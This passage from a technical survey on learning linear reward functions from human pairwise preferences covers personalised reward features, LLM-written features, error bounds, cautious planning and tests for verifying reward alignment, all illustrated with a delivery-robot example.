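Katz and colleagues kept four hand-written driving features (lane position, speed, heading and distance from another car) and added a fifth, a small neural network trained on each person's own choices. The reward stayed linear in the five features. Each of 15 people answered 100 questions for fitting and 75 for testing. The fifth feature improved predictions by 2% to 21% for 14 of them. The remaining person's answers were already the easiest to predict from the original four.

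For one participant, the learned feature rewarded driving straight ahead and dropped sharply on either side, while the hand-written version was smooth. A designer can discover this way that a feature has the wrong shape. Adding more than one learned feature brought little improvement. However, 70 comparisons per person is a small training set for a network, and Tien and colleagues' results show why better predictions alone don't guarantee better driving.

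A neural network can also supply all the features, as in the Atari method described earlier. The weights are then easy to estimate, but they have no obvious meaning, and any coincidental patterns the network has learned remain in the features.

### Shared features, personal weights

People may agree on which features matter but differ on how much each one matters. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use this to personalise language models. They train a network on answers from many people, with one set of features for everyone and a separate weight vector for each person. For a new person, they freeze the features and fit only the weights, which is again logistic regression.

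*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also learns shared features and personal weights together. This creates a new ambiguity. For any invertible matrix M,

w·φ = (Mᵀw)·(M⁻¹φ),

so one can transform the features and everyone's weights together without changing a single prediction. The individual features therefore need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. *FaST* (2025) avoids this by having a language model score each response on a list of features, so the weights are all that remains to learn.

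Learning shared features requires answers from many people. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's average loss in the training data and in the whole population. With m people, n answers each and a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))],

where g = ln(2/δ), V_within is the average variance of the loss within one person's answers, and V_between is the variance of the average loss between people. Suppose these variances are 0.04 and 0.01, and δ is 0.05:

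| People | Answers each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

More answers from the same 100 people barely help, though a designer still needs several answers from each person whose weights they want to learn. The bound applies to a single fixed model.

*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) reduces that number by writing each person's weights as a shared vector plus a personal deviation with a Gaussian prior. Suppose the delivery robot's customers share a road weight of −1, and their mud weights average −3 with a standard deviation of 1. A new customer chooses B over A once. That answer alone gives no finite maximum-likelihood estimate of the mud weight. With the prior, the answer moves the most probable value from −3 to −1.75, where A still scores slightly higher than B.

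*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) tests whether its method gives realistic estimates of the uncertainty about a person's weights. In simulations, the method's 90% intervals contained the true weights 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. But the simulated people followed exactly the model and prior that the method assumes, so these figures don't show how often the intervals would contain the true weights when a feature is missing.

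### Features written by a language model

In their 2026 study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues combine features written by a language model with weights learned from preferences. Their method, EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), never runs a policy or samples the environment:

1. One copy of Gemini 3 plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might want, discard objectives that the available observations cannot measure, and write a Python function for each of the rest.
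2. The model estimates a range for each feature's total over an episode. If a feature lies between a and b at each of H steps, its total usually lies between Ha and Hb.
3. The algorithm draws imaginary feature totals from these ranges and forms pairs that differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.
4. It asks about the most uncertain pair, adds the answer to the data and repeats. It then fits the weights by logistic regression or, for error-free answers, by linear programming.

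For error-free answers, the algorithm finds the lowest and highest margins that feasible weights can give each pair. If these margins have opposite signs, the pair's score is the difference between them. With the delivery robot's mud penalty between 1.5 and 6, the margin of A over F ranges from −0.5 to 4 and the margin of B over E ranges from −5 to 4, so the algorithm would ask about B and E.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic lockdowns (192 steps per episode), insulin dosing (5,760) and highway traffic (300), with two target rewards in each. They scored a learned reward by its rank correlation with the target over 500 real trajectories, where 1 means both rewards rank the trajectories in the same order and 0 means the rankings have no relation. The table shows the results when a language model wrote the reward directly from a very detailed description and when it used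 the same description to answer EARS's questions.

| Target reward | Written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown, with a penalty for tightening rules when infections are low | Near 0 | 0.32 |
| Lockdown, without that penalty | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost and low blood sugar | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

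EARS helped most where the reward involved a complicated trade-off and direct writing did badly. It helped little when the target was just average speed, which a language model can write down correctly. The small difference on the other traffic reward is well within the noise of three runs. With a less specific description, like one a careful person might write, EARS again did much better than direct writing on the first insulin reward (0.85 against 0.27), but on the first traffic reward it scored about zero while direct writing scored 0.27.

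In another test, the answers came from the target reward. With 2,000 noisy answers, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the lockdown rewards, 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin rewards, and 0.90 on the speed-only traffic reward, where 1,000 error-free answers gave the same score. Writing the reward directly from the detailed description scored higher on the second insulin reward (0.84) and the speed-only traffic reward (1.00).

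These scores may be somewhat too high. The target reward applies to real steps and can't be used to evaluate imaginary totals, so the researchers first fitted a substitute to the ranking of the same 500 trajectories they later used for scoring. The tests in which a language model answered the questions don't have this problem.

When EARS used the raw observations as features instead, its score fell from 0.94 to about zero on the second lockdown reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the second insulin reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that the algorithm then used its questions on irrelevant variables it was uncertain about.

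No human labelled the preferences in any of these tests. If people can answer such questions, imaginary totals have one advantage over real trajectories. The algorithm draws most features independently, so a question can vary two features separately even if they always change together in the world. But people who see only a list of totals can't react to anything missing from it, so a designer would still need to show them some real trajectories to find out whether the language model had forgotten a feature.

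## Turning the weights into a policy and testing the result

Once a designer has chosen the features and estimated their weights, the robot still has to act on them. The usual planner treats the estimated weights ŵ as if they were the true ones:

1. It gives each step the reward ŵ·φ.
2. It sets the value of terminal states to zero. For every other state, it repeatedly replaces the value with the best that any action offers, counting the expected reward of the step plus the discounted expected value of the next state.
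3. When the values stop changing, the policy takes the best action in each state.

This procedure is value iteration. If the process has too many states to list, reinforcement learning approximates the same result by trial and error, usually in a simulator.

### Why a planner seeks out errors in the weights

As with single trajectories, an error e = ŵ − w in the weights shifts the estimated value of a policy by e·μ(π), so the planner tends to select policies that the weights overrate as well as policies that are good. Suppose ten routes have the same true return and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate will be 1.5 too high. With a hundred routes, it will be 2.5 too high. With a linear reward, the errors all come from the same k weight errors, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

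Let μ* be the feature expectation of the truly best policy and μ̂ that of the policy the planner chooses.

1. The value loss is w·(μ* − μ̂).
2. Putting ŵ − e in place of w gives ŵ·(μ* − μ̂) + e·(μ̂ − μ*).
3. The planner chose μ̂ because it looks at least as good as μ* under ŵ, so the first term is zero or negative. The value loss is therefore at most e·(μ̂ − μ*).

An error in the weights is harmful only along the direction that separates the chosen policy from the best one. But the planner uses the faulty weights to choose μ̂, so μ̂ can be far from anything people have compared, as happened with the spinning robot arm.

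### How quickly the error shrinks

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error for linear rewards. They measure it with the matrix Σ, the average of zzᵀ over the n comparisons, where z is the feature difference. The quantity

‖e‖_Σ = √(eᵀΣe)

is the root-mean-square error in the predicted margins of the comparisons people answered. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

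‖e‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √(κ²(k + log(1/δ))/n + λB²).

The bound rests on these assumptions:

- The reward is exactly linear in known features, and no step's feature vector is longer than L.
- The true weights have length at most B and add up to zero, and the maximum-likelihood search considers only such weights.
- People follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, and their answers are independent.
- In each comparison of trajectories, both start from the same state.

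C is a universal constant that the paper doesn't specify, so the formula shows how the error scales but not how many answers to collect. Quadrupling the number of answers halves the error when λ is negligible. Doubling the number of features requires about twice as many answers for the same error.

The factor κ is 2 + e^m + e^−m, where m is the largest margin that the assumptions allow. (The paper writes γ for 1/κ.) For trajectories of H steps, the proof gives m = 2HLB. The printed lemma omits e^m and multiplies k by log(1/δ) instead of adding them. Both look like misprints. For single actions, the lemma states m = LB, but the proof uses 2LB.

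This factor makes the bound useless for estimating how many answers are needed. For the delivery robot, L is 1, B is at least 10.5 and the longest delivery has nine steps, so κ is about 10^82. Even if m were only 11, the margin between A and G, κ would be about 60,000, and the number of answers the bound requires grows with the square of κ. The standard errors from the fitted Hessian are far more useful, though they are only approximate for small samples.

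When each feature counts one kind of step, requiring the weights to add up to zero sets the constant added to every weight by convention, which is risky if episodes can end early. A designer can drop this requirement when λ is positive, because Zhu and colleagues' proof doesn't use it then.

Zhu and colleagues also treat full rankings of K options. Their bound for the Plackett-Luce estimate has a factor of K⁴ under the square root, while their bound for rankings broken into pairs does not. They attribute this factor to a loose analysis, because the Plackett-Luce estimate is provably more precise for large n. In simulations with three features and rankings of four or nine options, the Plackett-Luce estimate had the smaller error, and its advantage grew with K.

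### Coverage of the best policy

A small average error on past comparisons is useful only if those comparisons resemble the choices the robot now faces. For any vector x, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

|e·x| ≤ ‖e‖_(Σ+λI) × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) x‖.

The last factor is large when x points in a direction along which the compared options rarely differed. Zhu and colleagues set x to μ* − v, where v is a reference that the designer chooses. They call a bound on this factor a coverage assumption. The initial-state distribution p0 affects the factor because μ* is an average over starting states.

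The robot's 40 answers were split evenly between A with B and E with F. Let the reference policy take A and E, so that the best policy differs from it only at s2. If 20% of deliveries start at s2, x is 0.2 × (−6, 1, 0) and the coverage factor is 0.28. If 80% start there, the factor is 1.13, so the same answers give a guarantee four times as weak. If nobody had compared E with F, the factor would grow without limit as λ approached zero.

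### Acting on a lower confidence bound

Caution can remove the dependence on μ̂. Instead of trusting ŵ, the cautious planner considers every weight vector within the error bound and scores each policy by the worst of them:

cautious score = ŵ·(μ(π) − v) − f × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(μ(π) − v)‖,

where f is the bound on the error. The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. If the true weights are within the error bound, no policy's cautious score exceeds its true value relative to v.
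2. The planner picks the policy with the highest cautious score, so that score is at least as high as the best policy's.
3. The value loss is therefore at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its cautious score, which is at most 2f times its coverage factor.

The data now has to cover only the best policy well. With the plain estimate, the data also has to cover the chosen policy, which nobody knows in advance.

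Zhu and colleagues show the difference with four actions and the true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

People compare actions 1 and 2 in all but one of n questions, and actions 2 and 3 in the remaining one. That single answer is the only evidence about the first weight. With probability 0.27 the person wrongly prefers action 2 to action 3, which makes the estimated first weight positive. The planner then picks action 1 or 2 and loses at least 1, no matter how often people compare those two. The average loss therefore stays above 0.1. The theorem is stated for every n above 1, but the proof covers only n above 500. A mild ridge penalty doesn't help. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the estimated first weight after a wrong answer is still about 0.4.

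With a reference of zero, action 3 has a cautious score of 0. The penalty on actions 1 and 2 stays large as n grows, whereas the penalty on action 4 shrinks like 1/√n. A sufficiently cautious planner therefore takes action 3 at first, which loses only 0.1, and switches to action 4 once that action's penalty is small enough. Simulations with 10 to 500 answers confirmed that the loss from using the plain estimate persists, while the cautious planner's loss falls towards zero.

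The example is extreme, and asking people about actions 2 and 3 more often would also solve the problem. Caution is most useful when the designer can't ask any more questions.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the cautious planner's rate in general. With more than six features and enough data, every method loses at least a constant times Λ√(k/n) on some problem whose coverage factor is at most Λ. But the problems in the proof have weights of length at most 1, so the proof leaves open whether the enormous factor κ is avoidable.

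Planning requires known transitions, because it uses μ(π) for every policy. The penalty applies to the whole feature expectation rather than to each step, so ordinary value iteration can't maximise the score. For a small process, one can solve a convex optimisation problem over all achievable feature expectations. For neural rewards, Zhu and colleagues point to approximations, such as penalising a language model for moving far from its starting policy.

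### Two new routes for the delivery robot

Suppose the robot moves to a map with two routes to the goal. The short one has two road steps and two muddy steps, and the long one has ten road steps. The feature difference is (−8, 2, 0), so with the fitted weights (−0.40, −1.29) the short route is better by 3.19 − 2.58 = 0.60.

To find the standard error, write the new difference in terms of the two that people judged:

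(−8, 2) = −4/9 × (3, −2) + 10/9 × (−6, 1).

The two log-odds have variances of 0.313 and 0.267, so the variance of the new margin is (16/81) × 0.313 + (100/81) × 0.267 = 0.39 and its standard error is 0.63.

| Choice | Estimated margin | Standard error | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| F over E | 1.10 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Short over long | 0.60 | 0.63 | −0.42 |

The answers settle the choice between F and E but leave about a 17% chance that the long route is better than the short one. A cautious robot that normally takes the long route will therefore stay on it. That is a mistake here, because the short route is better by 2 under the true weights. If a muddy step were five times as bad as a road step, the long route would be better by 2 and the cautious choice would be correct. A designer who cares only about the average result should choose the short route.

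The outcome also depends on the reference, v. When v is the long route, the long route's cautious score is 0 and the short route's is −0.42. When v is the short route, the short route scores 0 and the long one −1.63. Subtracting a reference can therefore change the policy when the cautious estimate is used. Zhu and colleagues remark that it doesn't, but this is true only of the plain estimate. They recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. A robot's existing behaviour is also a sensible choice, because the robot then changes its behaviour only when the evidence supports the change.

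If the shares stayed the same, people would have to answer about 130 more of the old questions to bring the margin to two standard errors. Alternatively, about 37 direct comparisons of the two new routes would be enough.

### Learning while acting

A robot that can keep asking should seek out uncertain options instead of avoiding them. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, study a learner that runs two policies in each of T rounds and receives one preference between the resulting trajectories. Each round has three steps:

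1. Estimate the weights from all answers so far.
2. Keep every policy that no other policy clearly beats, given the remaining uncertainty.
3. From these, run the two policies whose expected features differ most in poorly known directions, and ask which trajectory is better.

The analysis assumes that the person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, and that the trajectory features, limits on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors, and the distribution of starting states are known. The features can describe the whole trajectory and need not be sums over steps. If the transitions are also known, the total value loss over T rounds grows like k√T, ignoring logarithms and constants such as κ. The average loss per round therefore falls like k/√T, regardless of the number of states. Unknown transitions add terms that grow with the numbers of states and actions.

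This method requires a person to be available in every round. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) instead collect all the trajectories before asking for any comparisons. Their algorithm learns the transitions without any reward, then greedily picks pairs of policies whose feature differences together cover all directions. It runs each pair once, and people compare the resulting trajectories in one batch. The algorithm then fits the weights by maximum likelihood and plans with them.

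The number of human answers needed to come within ε of the best value grows like κ²k²/ε², where k is the number of features. This leaves out logarithms, the horizon and the bounds on features and weights, and it doesn't depend on the number of states. For Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm, the number grows like (S²Ak + κ²k²)/ε², with S states and A actions. With 100 states, 4 actions, 3 features and κ = 22, the numerators are about 4,400 and 124,000. The robot still has to collect as many trajectories as before, but a person doesn't have to judge most of them.

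Zhan and colleagues assume a fixed horizon, a linear reward, answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a method that learns the transitions accurately enough for every policy under consideration. Since κ grows exponentially with the highest possible return, they propose comparing single actions by their optimal advantage, which is usually much smaller. For the delivery robot, no single wrong turn lowers the best achievable return by more than 3, so κ would be about 22 instead of 60,000. But people would then have to know the return from optimal behaviour, and the advantage would have to be linear in the features, which it isn't for this robot.

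Both methods search over policies in a way that may be impossible for realistic problems. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) credits Wu and Sun with the first efficient algorithm for linear processes. Their algorithm explores by adding random noise to the estimated reward. The paper extends this idea to kernels, which measure the similarity of two steps and can represent infinitely many features.

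They assume that the reward and the transition probabilities are both bounded and linear in the kernel's features. The kernel comes from the Matérn family, whose members describe functions of different smoothness. In each round, both policies start in the same state, and the round ends with one answer that follows the Bradley-Terry model. The algorithm fits the reward by penalised logistic regression and the transitions by a separate regression, adds random noise that is largest in little-explored directions, and plans with the result. Its computing time grows polynomially with the number of rounds.

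The average value loss goes to zero, but perhaps very slowly. It falls at least as fast as T to the power −(b − 1)²/(2b(b + 1)), where b > 1 is higher for smoother kernels and lower for states and actions with more dimensions. With b = 2, the power is −1/12, so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many under the √T rate for linear rewards. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible. If a designer can list a few adequate features, the linear assumption saves a great deal of feedback, at least according to these bounds.

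### Five tests of a learned reward

These guarantees hold only if the assumptions are right, so a designer also needs to test the result. The table shows the results of five tests on four sets of learned weights for the delivery robot. The held-out comparisons are A with B, F with E, A with G, and F with B. In each pair, a person who makes no errors prefers the first trajectory.

| Learned weights | Value loss | Cosine with true weights | Held-out pairs right, wrong, tied | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Half-space test |
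|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3, 1) | 0 | 0.575 | 4, 0, 0 | 1 | Pass |
| (−1, −2, 10) | 0 | 0.996 | 4, 0, 0 | 1 | Fail |
| (−1, −1, 10) | 2.4 | 0.982 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.29 | Fail |
| (1, −1, 12) | Unlimited | 0.963 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | Fail |

**Value loss** measures what the designer cares about, but computing it requires the true reward, so it is mainly useful in simulations. It also depends on the map and on p0. It is unaffected by mistakes in states the robot never reaches. For example, with the weights (−1, −2, 10), a robot that is already one step along B continues through the mud, although turning back is better by 1. The value loss is still zero because the robot never takes that first step on its own.

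**Held-out accuracy** needs only new answers from people. It counts a trivial mistake and a disastrous one equally, and it depends on which pairs the designer holds out. Pairs of equal length, for example, would not reveal the constant shift in (1, −1, 12). Noise limits the score, because even the true weights can't predict people's mistakes. The test can also miss causal confusion, as the earlier robot-arm experiments showed.

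**Distance between weights** also requires the true reward. The cosine of the angle between two weight vectors ignores their scale but treats every direction as equally important. The first set of weights has by far the lowest cosine because its goal weight is too small, yet it produces perfect behaviour. The last set has a much higher cosine but makes the agent wander endlessly. Changing a feature's units also changes the cosine.

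### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues introduced this coefficient in 2025 to compare a reward's ranking of trajectory pairs with a person's. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), the formula is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the two agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ those tied only for the person. The result runs from −1 to 1. For the weights (−1, −1, 10), F and B tie, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/√(4 × 3) = 0.29.

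If there are no ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1, so it misses the same errors. In the table, it ranks the robot that never arrives above the one that merely drives through mud. Its advantage is that it can be computed without the true reward. Muslimani and colleagues note that rival measures either require the true reward or don't give a continuous score that a designer can improve step by step.

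In a test of the coefficient, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted the eight reward weights for a simulated Moon lander to match an expert's preferences. Everyone could see the returns their weights gave to each pair of trajectories, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points). Seeing the coefficient also reduced the reported workload. Both groups still changed the weights more than 40 times on average, and 11 people are too few for a precise estimate of the benefit.

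Muslimani and colleagues then turned the coefficient into a training loss, Soft-TAC. The loss for each answer is 1 − tanh(αd), where d is the estimated return of the preferred trajectory minus that of the rejected one, and α sets the sensitivity. With α = 1/2, this is exactly twice the Bradley-Terry probability of the answer the person did not give. One mistaken answer can therefore add at most 2 to the total, whereas it can add an unlimited amount to the usual logarithmic loss.

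They prove that, as α grows, the weights that minimise the loss on error-free answers are exactly those that agree with every answer. Random mistakes don't change the minimiser of the expected loss, as long as each pair gets the right answer more than half the time. Rewards trained this way matched or beat those trained with the usual loss in three standard simulated tasks, and they captured different driving styles better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

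This robustness has a drawback for linear rewards. On the robot's 40 answers, the Soft-TAC loss keeps falling as the margins of A over B and F over E both grow, so the weights have no finite estimate unless the designer limits their length. The loss in effect depends only on which option the majority chose in each pair, while maximum likelihood also uses the shares of 80% and 75%, which is how it produced the estimate that a muddy step is about three times as bad as a road step.

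### Verifying alignment with half-spaces

The last test in the table follows *Value Alignment Verification*, in which Brown and colleagues look for a short "driver's test" that works for any robot. A robot is exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the person's. The test only has to check whether the robot's weights fall in an acceptable region, not determine their exact values.

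Checking that the person's best policy is optimal under the robot's weights is not enough. If all the weights are zero, every policy is optimal, including the person's, so the robot could follow any policy. Weights on the edge of the feasible set have the same problem. Strict inequalities exclude both cases. For the delivery robot, the two inequalities derived earlier for s1 and for the state one step along B become −2w_road > 0 and 5w_road − 2w_mud > 0. Preferring F to E at s2 adds −6w_road + w_mud > 0.

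A tester can check these against the robot's weights or ask the robot which of two trajectories it prefers. The weights (−1, −2, 10) fail the inequality for the state one step along B, which exposes the mistake that value loss missed. Brown and colleagues prove that exact verification is also possible from samples of the robot's rewards or from its optimal values, but not if the tester can only ask what action the robot would take. If the tester can design the environments, watching the robot in two of them is enough to verify alignment across an infinite family of decision processes.

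These guarantees assume that the robot plans perfectly and that its reward is linear in the same features as the person's. A robot could pass the test and still behave badly if it plans poorly or if its features leave out something the person cares about.

Exact verification also requires the tester to already know the person's reward. If people can only compare trajectories, Brown and colleagues suggest learning their reward first and generating the test from the estimate. The test's accuracy then depends on that estimate. If a designer builds the test from the same ŵ that the robot plans with, the robot will pass even when ŵ is wrong, so the test needs new answers from people.
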